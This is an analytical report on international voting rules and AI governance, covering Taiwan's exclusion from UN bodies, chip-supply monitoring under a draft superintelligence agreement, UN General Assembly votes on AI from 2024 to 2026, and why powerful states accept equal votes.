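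Tuvalu's transport minister, Simon Kofe, responded that his country was prepared to go to the International Court of Justice and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. In court, Tuvalu would not have to win over governments that fear American port fees. But even if Tuvalu won, the charge on ships' emissions would still need the votes of other IMO members.

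## Taiwan: a semiconductor power without a vote

Tuvalu can vote on shipping rules because other governments accept it as a state. Taiwan has about 2,400 times as many people and makes most of the world's advanced computer chips, but it has no vote at the IMO or in any other UN agency. Only a dozen countries, including Tuvalu, have diplomatic relations with Taiwan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan and the International Community* (2025).

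Before an organization can give each state one vote, its members have to agree on what counts as a state. The usual legal test comes from the Montevideo Convention, which governments in the Americas signed in 1933. It requires a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. What the territory can produce is irrelevant. Taiwan has more people than two-thirds of UN members. It elects its own government, and the People's Republic of China (PRC), which claims the island, has never controlled it. But Taiwan still officially calls itself the Republic of China (ROC) and has never formally declared itself a separate state, so some international lawyers doubt that it is one.

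In practice, existing members decide whom to let in, and they do not always apply the test. In 1945 they admitted Ukraine, whose foreign policy Moscow controlled.

### The votes of October 1971

The ROC was a founding member of the UN and held China's permanent seat on the Security Council. After losing the mainland to the Communists in 1949, its government moved to Taiwan but kept the seat for another 22 years. The ROC and the Communist government each claimed to represent all of China, so both claimed its UN seat.

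From 1961 the United States protected the ROC with a voting rule. That year the General Assembly decided that any change in China's representation was an "important question", which requires a two-thirds majority. In 1970 a proposal to seat the PRC received a majority of 51 votes to 49 but fell far short of two-thirds.

On 25 October 1971 the United States and its partners asked the Assembly to apply the higher threshold again to any proposal that would deprive the ROC of its representation. The motion needed only a simple majority but failed by 55 votes to 59, with 15 abstentions, according to UN Photo's *General Assembly Recognizes People's Republic of China as Only Legitimate Representative*. It would have passed if three of the 59 had voted for it.

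The Assembly then voted on a proposal by Albania and 22 other countries, which became resolution 2758. It passed by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions. Two-thirds of the 111 votes was 74, so the resolution would have met the higher threshold anyway. But the motion's failure may still have mattered by leading some governments to join the winning side. At least 17 of the 76 countries that voted for the resolution had not voted against the motion earlier that evening, and a 1971 news report reprinted by Dawn says the landslide began with the American defeat.

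*Letter dated 26 October 1971 from the Secretary-General* (Thant, 1971) gives the full text of the resolution. It restores "all its rights" to the PRC and recognizes its government's representatives as "the only legitimate representatives of China to the United Nations". It also expels "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", then the ROC's president, from the UN and all related organizations. The resolution does not mention Taiwan or the Republic of China by name.

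The resolution's supporters argued that they were only deciding who spoke for China, not admitting a new member or expelling an old one. This argument had a large practical advantage because the ROC could have vetoed an admission or an expulsion in the Security Council, whereas the Assembly could decide on representation without the Council's approval.

The United States had also drafted a compromise that would have seated the PRC and let the ROC stay. The Assembly never voted on it, because resolution 2758 had already settled who would represent China. Today Taiwan would have to apply as a new member, and the PRC could veto the application in the Security Council. When Taiwan applied in 2007, the UN Secretariat cited resolution 2758 and returned the application before the Council could consider it.

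### What the resolution settled

Beijing reads the resolution as covering Taiwan as well as the Chinese seat. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China’s Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (2025) argues that the UN accepts representatives only from sovereign states and that Taiwan is a part of China, so Taiwan has no right to send any. The ministry says the resolution does not call Chiang's delegates representatives of the ROC because that description would have been improper after the ROC lost the right to represent China in 1949. It adds that UN lawyers regard Taiwan as a province of China "with no separate status".

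According to the Taipei Times (2025), Taiwan's foreign ministry replied that the resolution neither makes Taiwan part of China nor lets the PRC represent it at the UN. The US government agrees that the resolution does not bar Taiwan from taking part in the UN system. Since 2024, the European Parliament and the parliaments of six countries, including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, have passed motions challenging Beijing's interpretation.

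The United States does not recognize Taiwan as a state and takes no position on who has sovereignty over it. According to the Congressional Research Service, US policy since 1994 has been to support Taiwan's membership only in organizations that do not require statehood. In organizations that do, the United States asks for "meaningful participation", which need not include a vote.

Taipei and Washington have the better argument about the text. The Assembly can decide who sits in it, but it has no general power to decide who owns a territory. Beijing's own paper calls the one-China principle the "premise and foundation" of the resolution, and a resolution can't prove its own premise. But in 1971 both claimants considered the island part of China, so the Assembly had little reason to mention it, and its silence shouldn't be read as a deliberate choice to leave Taiwan's status open.

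Beijing has the stronger position in practice, since UN offices have followed its reading of Resolution 2758 for decades. The German Marshall Fund's *Exposing the PRC’s Distortion of UN General Assembly Resolution 2758* attributes this partly to Chinese pressure on UN officials and partly to the rule of one state, one vote. A speaker at the U.S.-Asia Law Institute similarly says that states of the global South form the majority at the UN and tend to back China.

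### An observer in Geneva and a guest in Montreal

After 1971, Taiwan still attended some UN meetings when Beijing allowed it. From 2009 to 2016 it was an observer at the World Health Assembly, able to speak but not vote. Taiwan's president for most of that time, Ma Ying-jeou, had improved relations with Beijing. His successor, Tsai Ing-wen, would not accept that Taiwan and the mainland both belong to "one China", and the invitations stopped in 2017.

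ICAO made an even more limited arrangement. In 2013 the president of its Council invited Taiwanese aviation officials to the Assembly as his personal guests. Their badges read "Chinese Taipei CAA", according to the Taipei Times (2013), which also cites reports in Taiwan's media that he sent the invitation at Beijing's suggestion. China Daily's *Taiwan invited to attend civil aviation assembly* (2013) reports that China's aviation authority had required that Taiwan's presence not imply that there are two Chinas.

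ICAO has not invited Taiwan since. Before the September 2025 Assembly, Taiwan asked to attend as a guest again, and the US House Foreign Affairs Committee (2025) wrote to ICAO's Council president in support. Taiwanese officials campaigned from outside the meeting, according to Taiwan Today's *Taiwan calls for ICAO participation from sidelines of 42nd assembly* (2025).

In May 2026 the World Health Assembly kept Taiwan out for the tenth year in a row. Focus Taiwan's *Ally proposal fails, keeping Taiwan out of WHA* describes the usual debate, in which two members speak for inviting Taiwan and two speak against. Palau and Paraguay argued that Taiwan's absence slows the sharing of information about disease. China and Pakistan opposed them, and the Assembly's president left the proposal off the agenda without counting votes. Xinhua's *World Health Assembly rejects Taiwan-related proposal for 10th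 consecutive year* reports that China's delegate called the supposed gap in disease control "sheer nonsense", saying that Beijing already arranges for Taiwan to join WHO's technical work.

Deciding membership by majority vote, without a veto, would probably not have helped Taiwan. WHO can already admit a state from outside the UN by a simple majority, and no state has a veto. But when Taiwan applied for full membership in 2007, 148 members voted against even discussing the application and 17 voted to discuss it. Palestine joined UNESCO under a stricter rule because 107 governments supported it. Neither assembly asked what the applicant could contribute to health or science.

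Taiwan was invited to Geneva and Montreal, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that resolution 2758 prohibits any Taiwanese presence. But the invitations came only with Beijing's consent, which suggests that winning the legal argument would not get Taiwan invited back.

### What an AI body would need from Taiwan

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other companies design, including most of Nvidia's AI processors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculations in an AI system, at around 90 per cent. That figure covers the whole company, which has also made advanced chips in Arizona since late 2024. But most of its advanced plants are still in Taiwan, where it introduces its newest manufacturing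 processes.

Other places also have essential parts of the supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and two or three companies, mostly South Korean, dominate the market for the special memory that AI processors need. China has begun to build its own supply chain. An AI body could therefore put some pressure on chipmaking through the Netherlands and South Korea, which have votes at the UN. But this pressure would have little effect on machines TSMC has already installed.

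To know where all the world's AI chips were, the body would have to account for individual wafers, the round slices of silicon on which TSMC prints many processors at once. One wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. Workers test the processors, cut them apart and package them with memory, often at another plant in Taiwan, and other companies then build them into servers. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require owners to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. A single missing wafer could therefore supply about three such clusters, if someone could also get the memory and packaging.

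Counting chips only at data centres would miss that wafer. Inspectors would need access to the factories and packaging plants, and to records of what each plant made and who bought it. They would also depend on a government that can stop a shipment, search a warehouse and prosecute a company for false reports, and in Taiwan only the government in Taipei can do these things. Beijing could sign a chip treaty on behalf of all China, but it could not give inspectors access to factories in Taiwan.

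Taiwan already controls some chip exports. In June 2025 it began requiring permits for sales to Huawei and SMIC, two of China's most important chip companies. It has also tried to use chips to defend its diplomatic status. South Africa, under Chinese pressure, had ordered Taiwan to move its unofficial office out of the capital. In September 2025 Taiwan announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, then suspended them within days when South Africa asked for talks.

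An AI body could adopt a rule on chip factories by 193 votes to none and still have no authority over the most important ones, which are in Taiwan. Taiwan would have no legal duty under a treaty it was not allowed to join, though it might well cooperate, since it relies on the United States for weapons and TSMC relies on American customers, software and equipment.

### Membership without statehood

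Some organizations have avoided the question of statehood by basing membership on control of the activity they regulate. The WTO accepts any "separate customs territory" with full control over its foreign trade. Taiwan joined in January 2002, three weeks after China, as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, or "Chinese Taipei" for short. It has the same vote and the same right to object to a consensus as any other member.

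Fisheries bodies use a similar idea. Taiwan has one of the world's largest distant-water fishing fleets, and rules for tuna would work badly if its boats ignored them. The treaty behind the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission therefore lets a "fishing entity" such as Taiwan accept its rules in writing and take part in decisions alongside members that include China.

| Form of participation | Example | Does Taiwan have a say in decisions? | What it depends on |
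|---|---|---|---|
| Separate customs territory | WTO | Yes, with a full vote | The founding treaty |
| Fishing entity | Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission | Yes | An annex to the founding treaty |
| Observer or guest | World Health Assembly, 2009 to 2016; ICAO, 2013 | No | A new invitation to each meeting |
| Arrangement through a company | TSMC under American export rules | No | Foreign law or a contract |

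Observer status is the easiest to grant and to lose. Taiwan was a permanent observer at the Central American Parliament from 1999 until 2023, when the parliament voted to expel it and gave the role to China.

A Taiwanese company can cooperate with an international agency without anyone deciding whether Taiwan is a state. American export rules cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, and in 2020 the United States used them to stop TSMC from supplying Huawei. An international agency has no comparable law, so it would need a contract with TSMC, much as WHO would need contracts with companies under the planned system for sharing pathogens. The contract could give inspectors access to TSMC's plants and records, but it would not cover other Taiwanese chipmakers or replace customs officers and courts.

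The WTO's approach would suit an AI body best, because it gives Taiwan both duties and a vote. The body could admit any territory that controls its own chip exports. But Hong Kong and Macao have their own seats at the WTO and might qualify as well. China could then end up with three votes, as the Soviet Union did at the UN in 1945. Beijing would also have to accept the rule in the founding treaty. It accepted Taiwan in the WTO when it badly wanted to join itself.

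### Taiwan in the draft agreement on superintelligence

The draft by Scher and colleagues, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, would stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. The United States and China would lead the coalition, each with a veto. The draft relies on monitoring chip production, so it has to address Taiwan.

Scher and colleagues propose that Taiwan follow the agreement without becoming a party, by declaring itself bound by the agreement's principles and opening its sites to inspection. They take this idea from nuclear energy, where the IAEA inspects Taiwan's facilities under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States, and Taiwan considers itself bound by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

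Taiwan's nuclear arrangement is a useful precedent, but a weaker one than they suggest. They describe Taiwan as following the Non-Proliferation Treaty without having signed it, but the ROC signed it in 1968 and ratified it in 1970, while it still held China's seat at the UN. The arrangement therefore preserved promises Taiwan had already made as a recognized government, whereas a new AI agreement would have no such promises to build on. The United States also had more leverage over Taiwan's nuclear programme, for which it supplied reactors and fuel, than it has over Taiwan's chips, which American companies buy.

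The draft's trade rules create another difficulty, because members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to anyone outside the agreement. Read literally, the rules would cut TSMC off from ASML's machines if Taiwan followed the agreement without joining it. The special arrangement would have to treat Taiwan as a member for trade purposes, even though it would not be one in decision-making.

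Taiwan would then have most of the duties of membership and no say over the rules. Scher and colleagues expect that the council leading the coalition might later add states with particular leverage over AI. Taiwan has such leverage, but as a non-party it could not take a seat. It would also have reason to worry about Chinese inspectors in its factories, because China threatens to take the island by force. The IAEA lets governments refuse individual inspectors, and Taiwan would probably want the same right.

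Beijing could veto the whole arrangement, but it has a reason not to, because without inspections in Taiwan it could not check how many chips its main rival was getting. The IAEA's solution might also make agreement easier. The agency's reports list the island's facilities under "Taiwan, China", while its inspectors deal with the people who run them.

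## General Assembly votes on AI

In 2026 the United States lost two recorded votes on civilian AI at the UN, and China voted with the majority both times. In 2024 each had supported the other's AI resolution, and the General Assembly had adopted both resolutions without a vote.

The table lists the main decisions on AI and autonomous weapons. Drafts on weapons usually go first to the Assembly's First Committee and drafts on economic questions to its Second Committee. Every member sits on both committees, and the Assembly then decides again in plenary session.

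| Date | Decision | For, against, abstaining | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Resolution 78/241 on autonomous weapons | 152, 4, 11 | For | Abstained |
| March 2024 | Resolution 78/265 on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | No vote | Led the text | Co-sponsored it |
| July 2024 | Resolution 78/311 on helping developing countries use AI | No vote | Supported it | Led the text |
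| December 2024 | Resolution 79/62 on autonomous weapons | 166, 3, 15 | For | Abstained |
| August 2025 | Resolution 79/325 creating the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | No vote | Did not block consensus | Did not block consensus |
| December 2025 | Resolution on AI in the military domain | 167, 5, 5 | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| 12 February 2026 | Appointment of the Scientific Panel | 117, 2, 2 | Against | For |
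| 24 November 2026 | Russian draft on AI governance (Second Committee) | 79, 57, 47 | Against | For |

### Agreement in 2024 and 2025

The Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024. It called for respect for human rights in the design and use of AI systems, and more than 120 other members backed the American text, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). The Morning Star, a British newspaper, lists China as a co-sponsor.

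In July the Assembly adopted China's resolution, which asked governments to widen developing countries' access to AI. According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, the resolution had 140 supporters. Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum" for governing AI. He also criticized American plans to restrict investment in China's AI industry. Both countries' resolutions were recommendations, so each government could support the other's without giving up anything in that dispute.

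Resolution 79/325 of August 2025 went further by setting up the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel of 40 experts. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, which took months. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but still wanted more help for developing countries. The EU had pressed for the Panel's scientific independence.

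The United States could have forced a vote on the Panel in August. At the same meeting, it demanded one on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and lost 114 to 1. It let the AI text pass without a vote but objected to the Panel less than six months later, so its earlier silence was poor evidence of support.

### The vote on the Scientific Panel

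UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the 40 members for appointment by the Assembly. The Associated Press reports that he chose them from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. They include two American and two Chinese experts, and all members serve in a personal capacity for three years.

The United States requested a recorded vote on the list as a whole. Its representative, Lauren Lovelace, argued that the Panel went far beyond what the UN was set up to do. "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate," she said, according to AP. She also objected to how Guterres selected the members, and warned that authoritarian governments might influence international bodies with authority over AI. The United States would work with "like-minded nations" instead.

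The legal objection to the Panel is weak, because the UN Charter lets the Assembly discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and set up bodies to help it. The Panel reviews existing research and cannot regulate a company. The political objection is stronger. Governments that want binding rules could later use the Panel's findings to argue for them, so a government that opposes such rules has some reason to resist the Panel from the start.

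Uruguay, replying for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had requested a vote and called for international frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. China voted in favour and wanted the Panel to treat help for developing countries as a "core issue". America's allies in Europe and Asia also voted in favour, as did Russia.

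Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the list of 40 experts. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian expert, Andrei Neznamov, because of what it described as his close links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The vote covered the whole list, so Ukraine could not vote against Neznamov alone.

Another 72 members did not cast a recorded vote. If all of them had voted against, the Panel would still have won by 117 to 74, but without a two-thirds majority. The vote count alone does not show why they didn't vote. Some may have wanted to avoid offending the United States. Others may have had no instructions or no diplomat available that afternoon, and a few may have lost their vote because of unpaid dues.

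Many of the countries that cast no vote were developing countries. The Group of 77 and China have 134 members, so at least 17 did not vote for the Panel, even though the group's speaker supported it. Two of these were Paraguay and Tunisia, and the others, at least 15, cast no vote.

### The Russian draft of November 2026

On 24 November the Second Committee approved a Russian draft on supporting the work of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The Russian news site 72news.ru, citing the state agency TASS, names Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The draft affirms the UN's role in discussing non-military AI and calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. Vedomosti reports that it also warns against a handful of companies and states monopolizing AI.

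Sources disagree on the number of abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release, gives 47, while Russian reports such as Kommersant's give 42. The figure does not affect the result, because abstentions do not count. Of the 136 votes cast for or against, 79 were in favour:

79 / 136 ≈ 58 per cent.

That is a simple majority, which is all a committee needs. Under a two-thirds rule, 79 votes in favour would have been enough only with 39 or fewer against, and there were 57.

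The majority was also fragile. The vote would have been tied, and the draft would have failed, if 22 of the abstaining members had voted against it or if 11 supporters had changed sides. If China alone had switched, the draft would still have passed by 78 to 58, but China would have needed only ten other supporters to switch with it to defeat the draft. Governments that depend on Chinese loans or trade might have followed, so China can have much more influence over such a vote than its one ballot gives it.

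Nakanune.ru, another Russian news site, lists Brazil, Egypt, India, Iran, Qatar and China among the supporters. EconoTimes gives the main opponents' reasons. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that it departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, had mainly procedural objections. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland voted against the draft too.

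Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused Western governments of using tricks to delay important decisions. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, presents the draft as a challenge to the West and leaves out the procedural dispute. Many of the states that voted against the draft had voted for the Panel in February, so their votes against it do not show that they opposed a UN role in AI.

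Developing countries did not vote as a bloc either. Mexico voted in favour but asked members to respect the mandates they had already given the two institutions. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured resources to take part meaningfully in the next Global Dialogue. Russia, Belarus and Mexico voted in favour but do not belong to the Group of 77 and China, so at most 76 of the group's 134 members, little more than half, can have voted for the draft. The group has enough members to carry a two-thirds vote on its own if they all vote together.

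Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, calls the vote the deepest institutional split on AI that the UN has recorded. The count was much closer than the others in the table, but the governments disagreed partly about procedure and Russia's wording, so the vote is a poor measure of how many of them would accept limits on AI.

The draft still needs the approval of the full Assembly, which is due to consider it in December 2026.

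### Autonomous weapons and military AI

The United States used to vote with the majority on autonomous weapons. It supported the Assembly's 2023 and 2024 resolutions, which expressed concern about weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. China abstained on both, Russia voted against both, and India opposed the first and abstained on the second.

In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a separate resolution on AI in the military domain by 167 votes to 5. The United Nations lists Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States as voting against. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. China was in neither group, so it either voted in favour or did not vote.

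The United States and Russia both voted against the text on military AI, which passed, but they voted on opposite sides over the Scientific Panel two months later. The military AI text only arranged informal exchanges in Geneva where states could discuss a report by the Secretary-General. It did not ban any weapon or require any army to change its equipment.

The large majorities have not produced binding rules on autonomous weapons either. 72news.ru reports that governments have postponed UN discussions on regulating AI-based weapons until 2028. Governments that don't want to be bound can lose a General Assembly vote and still delay a treaty during negotiations.

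### Have the United States and China lost together?

In the votes in the table, the United States and China never both voted against a text that passed. In both recorded votes on civilian AI, China voted with the majority and the United States voted against. In the two votes on autonomous weapons, the United States voted with the majority and China abstained.

The table omits a December 2025 resolution in which the Assembly demanded that humans keep control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. A shared defeat is more plausible on that vote, because both countries have nuclear weapons and so had a reason to resist instructions from states without them. The answer above does not apply to that vote.

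None of the recorded votes on civilian AI concerned a proposal to restrict frontier developers in both the United States and China. A cap on training compute would do so, and might give the two governments a common reason to object. The 2026 votes therefore provide little evidence of whether the rest of the world would unite against both.

Some governments have called for stronger measures without putting them to a vote. Mills reports that in September 2026 Finland and Norway led a declaration by 22 countries that called for mandatory testing of frontier AI before release and raised the possibility of an oversight body modelled on the IAEA. The United States, China and the United Kingdom did not sign. The signatories are far short of a majority of the Assembly, though other countries might vote for parts of the declaration.

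### Washington and Beijing on who should govern AI

The United States and China took opposing positions at the Security Council in September 2026. According to CNews, a Russian technology site, the American representative rejected global governance of AI and opposed shifting responsibility to international organizations. China called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety. China's Fu Cong argued that the opposing position would help some major powers keep their technological lead through monopoly and digital hegemony, a remark evidently aimed at the United States. President Trump told the UN that his country was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay ahead.

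Both positions suit the governments that hold them. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, and a body with equal votes could give states that have no compute a say over it. China is behind in compute, and its emphasis on access and development appeals to the many governments that feel excluded. Mills cites a UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the UN's 193 members, most of them in the global South, took no part in seven prominent AI governance initiatives. These states have a legitimate complaint, regardless of what Beijing gains by supporting it.

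Lovelace's warning about authoritarian influence also has some basis. North Korea and Belarus co-sponsored the Russian draft, and a majority can form at the UN without most democracies. But the warning doesn't apply well to the Scientific Panel because, of America's democratic allies that voted, nearly all supported the panel.

China has not shown that it would obey a majority on AI. The votes in which it supported the UN's role create no legal duty to restrain its own companies, and it has founded WAICO as a separate organization. In October it published its "Xiong'an Vision", which, according to Mills, calls for more open-source cooperation and for AI regulation centred on the UN. A better test would be whether China complied with inspections that a majority had approved over its opposition.

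### What the lost votes changed

Despite the American vote against it, the Panel held its first meeting on 3 March 2026, three weeks after the appointment, and released a preliminary report on 1 July. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report covers seven subjects, including the science of AI, its economic effects, security and human rights. The Panel warned that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late for governments to act on it.

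Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of its two co-chairs, said science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The other co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, said the forces driving AI forward would not deliver its benefits. The United States could vote against the experts but could not veto what they wrote.

The report's influence depends on whether governments trust it. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for 134 developing countries before joining an American think tank, makes this point in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments need assessments that take account of politics, but scientists need enough freedom from politics to be credible. A dispute over one member, such as Ukraine's complaint about Neznamov, could damage governments' trust. The United Kingdom asked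 the Panel to publish how it would write its reports and settle disagreements.

None of these decisions on civilian AI legally required a state to limit AI development. The Panel has no power to enter a laboratory or demand a company's unpublished test results, so it depends heavily on what developers choose to disclose. The United States and China can both ignore its findings, although China voted for the Panel.

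The Global Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva a few days after the report appeared. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reproduces the clause that scheduled the Dialogue's first full session alongside a UN technology summit. The second session is due in New York in 2027. Every member can attend, but members still need money for flights and specialists, which is why Zambia asked for secured resources before supporting another resolution.

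## Why powerful states accept equal votes

The United States and China could let AI resolutions pass without a vote in 2024 because neither government has to obey General Assembly resolutions. According to Forethought, powerful states deliberately made these resolutions non-binding because they expected the majority to outvote them in the Assembly.

The same reasoning can explain equal voting more generally. Powerful states have more at stake in an organization than weaker states do, and they can manage better without it. Because equal votes give control to weaker states, powerful states are likely to accept equal votes only if the decisions do not bind them or if they have another safeguard, such as a council seat, consensus, ratification, control of money or the freedom to leave.

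Suppose, for illustration, that membership of an organization is worth 10 to every state. Outside it, a powerful state could still get 6 and a small state 1. There is a 30 per cent chance that the majority will adopt a binding decision that costs the powerful state 20 and the small state 4. The small state can expect 10 − (0.3 × 4) = 8.8, so it joins. The powerful state's choice depends on the terms:

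| Terms of membership | What the powerful state can expect | Does it join? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes and binding decisions | 10 − (0.3 × 20) = 4 | No |
| Decisions are only recommendations | 10 | Yes |
| A council seat cuts the chance of losing to 10 per cent | 10 − (0.1 × 20) = 8 | Yes |
| Members can leave before a decision binds them | (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × 6) = 8.8 | Yes |

The right to leave does not help the small state in this example, because it would lose 4 by obeying the decision and 9 by leaving.

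### What a majority can take

*Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) compares the drawbacks of different voting rules. In passages quoted in *Lit review of some international organisations*, another version of Forethought's note, Posner and Sykes explain that any state can hold out for payment under unanimity, while under majority rule the majority can take from the minority even when the minority loses more than the majority gains.

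Ten states have equal votes and decide by majority. A proposal that would benefit nine of them by 1 unit each and harm the tenth by 20 would pass by nine votes to one, although the group would lose 11 overall. A proposal that would benefit the tenth state by 20 and harm the others by 1 each would fail by one vote to nine, although the group would gain 11. Under unanimity the harmful proposal would fail, but the useful one would pass only if the tenth state compensated all the others.

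An organization's founders can reduce this danger by limiting what the majority may decide. Posner and Sykes therefore treat the scope of a body's authority, including whether its decisions are binding, as part of the voting system. Making it easy to leave can also help. Posner and Sykes argue that a member of the GATT, the old trade agreement, could quit or stop complying if the others exploited it. Since all members gained from the agreement, none wanted to start its collapse.

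But Posner and Sykes blame unsatisfactory voting rules less on great powers than on the difficulty of designing a rule that is efficient and also protects members' legitimate interests. In theory, they would solve this with quadratic voting, in which a state pays the square of the number of votes it buys. One vote costs 1, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. Because each extra vote costs more than the last, a state that cares 20 times as much as another buys about 20 times as many votes. The tenth state could then defeat the harmful proposal by about 20 votes to 9.

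Quadratic voting works only if a government's spending reflects how much it cares. A rich government can outspend a poorer one on a matter it cares about less. And because the price is the square of the number of votes bought, two allies that buy five votes each pay a total of 50 for ten votes that would cost one state 100. Posner and Sykes themselves do not expect organizations to adopt the system soon.

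### What founders chose

In *Balancing design objectives*, Blake and Payton (2015) collected the voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organizations founded between 1944 and 2005, about 80 per cent of those they identified. They sorted the rules into unanimity, majority voting with equal votes, and weighted voting. For each organization, they used the rule that its highest organ originally had for ordinary business, and left out special rules such as those for admitting members.

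They then estimated how an organization's features changed the chance that its founders would choose a particular rule:

| Feature of the organization | Change in the estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Bank or fund | Weighted voting, up 76 percentage points |
| Regulates trade in a commodity | Weighted voting, up 30 points |
| A major power among the founders | Weighted voting, up 8 points |
| Deals with international security | Unanimity, up 48 points |
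| Other economic organization | Unanimity, up 36 points |

The number of founders also mattered a great deal. For organizations outside economics and security that had no major power among their founders, the estimated chance of unanimity fell from roughly one in two with about five founders to close to zero with more than 40. At that larger size, the estimated chance of majority voting with equal votes was above 90 per cent.

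The results for banks and security bodies fit the thesis, since states wanted more than an equal vote where their money or safety was at stake. The result for major powers fits less well, because even with a major power among the founders, an organization outside economics and security had at most about a 15 per cent chance of weighted voting. Major powers may have found other safeguards in these bodies or thought they needed none. Blake and Payton's data cannot show which, because they do not record whether an organization's decisions bind its members.

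*Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) scores 72 organizations, as they stood in 2010, on "pooling", the extent to which states give up their individual power to block decisions. The score takes into account legal force as well as voting rules, so an organization scores highest if a simple majority can take a binding decision that needs no ratification. The paper applies this test to six kinds of decision, including policy, the budget and the admission of members.

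If the thesis is right, states should pool less authority when one member is much stronger than the rest. Hooghe and Marks found no significant effect, though their margin of error doesn't rule out a modest one. Organizations with more members pooled more authority, and those that dealt with more subjects pooled less. Organizations with weighted votes or reserved council seats pooled slightly more, as the thesis predicts, but the evidence was weak.

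Inequality between members did have a clear effect on secretariats, which had less authority to propose policies, draft budgets or start other decisions in organizations with one dominant member. A powerful state may therefore worry more about an independent secretariat than about equal votes. Hooghe and Marks scored only formal rules, however, so an organization where members avoid voting or ignore the results could still score high on pooling.

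### Equal votes that do bind

The UN budget, postal rates and ICAO's rules for flights over the high seas all bind states that voted against them. Supporters of the thesis can point to a safeguard in each case, since powerful states have withheld money, threatened to leave or won seats on a council. But if the ability to break a rule counts as a safeguard, no evidence could contradict the thesis, because a powerful state can break almost any rule.

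A fairer test counts only the safeguards written into the rules when governments accepted equal votes. By this test the UN budget is an exception, because no state can veto it and the Charter has no withdrawal clause. The great powers may have accepted this because the early budgets were small.

States have also long accepted binding majority votes on narrow technical subjects. Forethought traces the practice to nineteenth-century technical unions, where unanimity was impractical and the delegates were often experts, who minded losing a vote less than diplomats did.

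A powerful state may even want majority voting so that it can bind others. Hooghe and Marks recall that President Charles de Gaulle brought the European Community to a standstill in 1965 because he feared that France would lose votes on farm policy. Britain had a weighted vote but could still be outvoted, and two decades later Margaret Thatcher's government studied what it might lose under majority voting. It found the greatest risks in social and environmental policy. Thatcher accepted more majority voting anyway because she thought vetoes on market reform were the greater danger.

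### The International Seabed Authority

In the 1970s governments began to negotiate over mining the deep seabed beyond national waters, which holds nickel, cobalt and other metals. Only a few countries had the technology to build such an industry. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, put these minerals under an International Seabed Authority, which would license mining companies and share the royalties among its members. Each member has one vote in the Authority's Assembly.

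Rich countries found it hard to argue for weighted votes on seabed mining. The legal scholar Stephen Zamora, quoted in *Lit review of some international organisations*, pointed out in 1980 that the new industry had no major producers or consumers. Commodity organizations could weight votes by trade, but there was no trade in seabed minerals yet.

The United States voted against the Convention. President Reagan objected that its decision-making rules did not protect American interests and that later amendments could bind the United States without its consent. He also opposed the compulsory transfer of mining technology.

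In 1994 governments changed the rules to meet these objections. The Authority's Council has 36 members. Three groups of four, called chambers, represent large consumers or importers of the minerals, the largest investors in seabed mining, and major exporters of the minerals. Developing countries among the other 24 members form a fourth chamber. If the Council cannot reach consensus, most major decisions need a two-thirds majority, and a majority of any chamber can block them.

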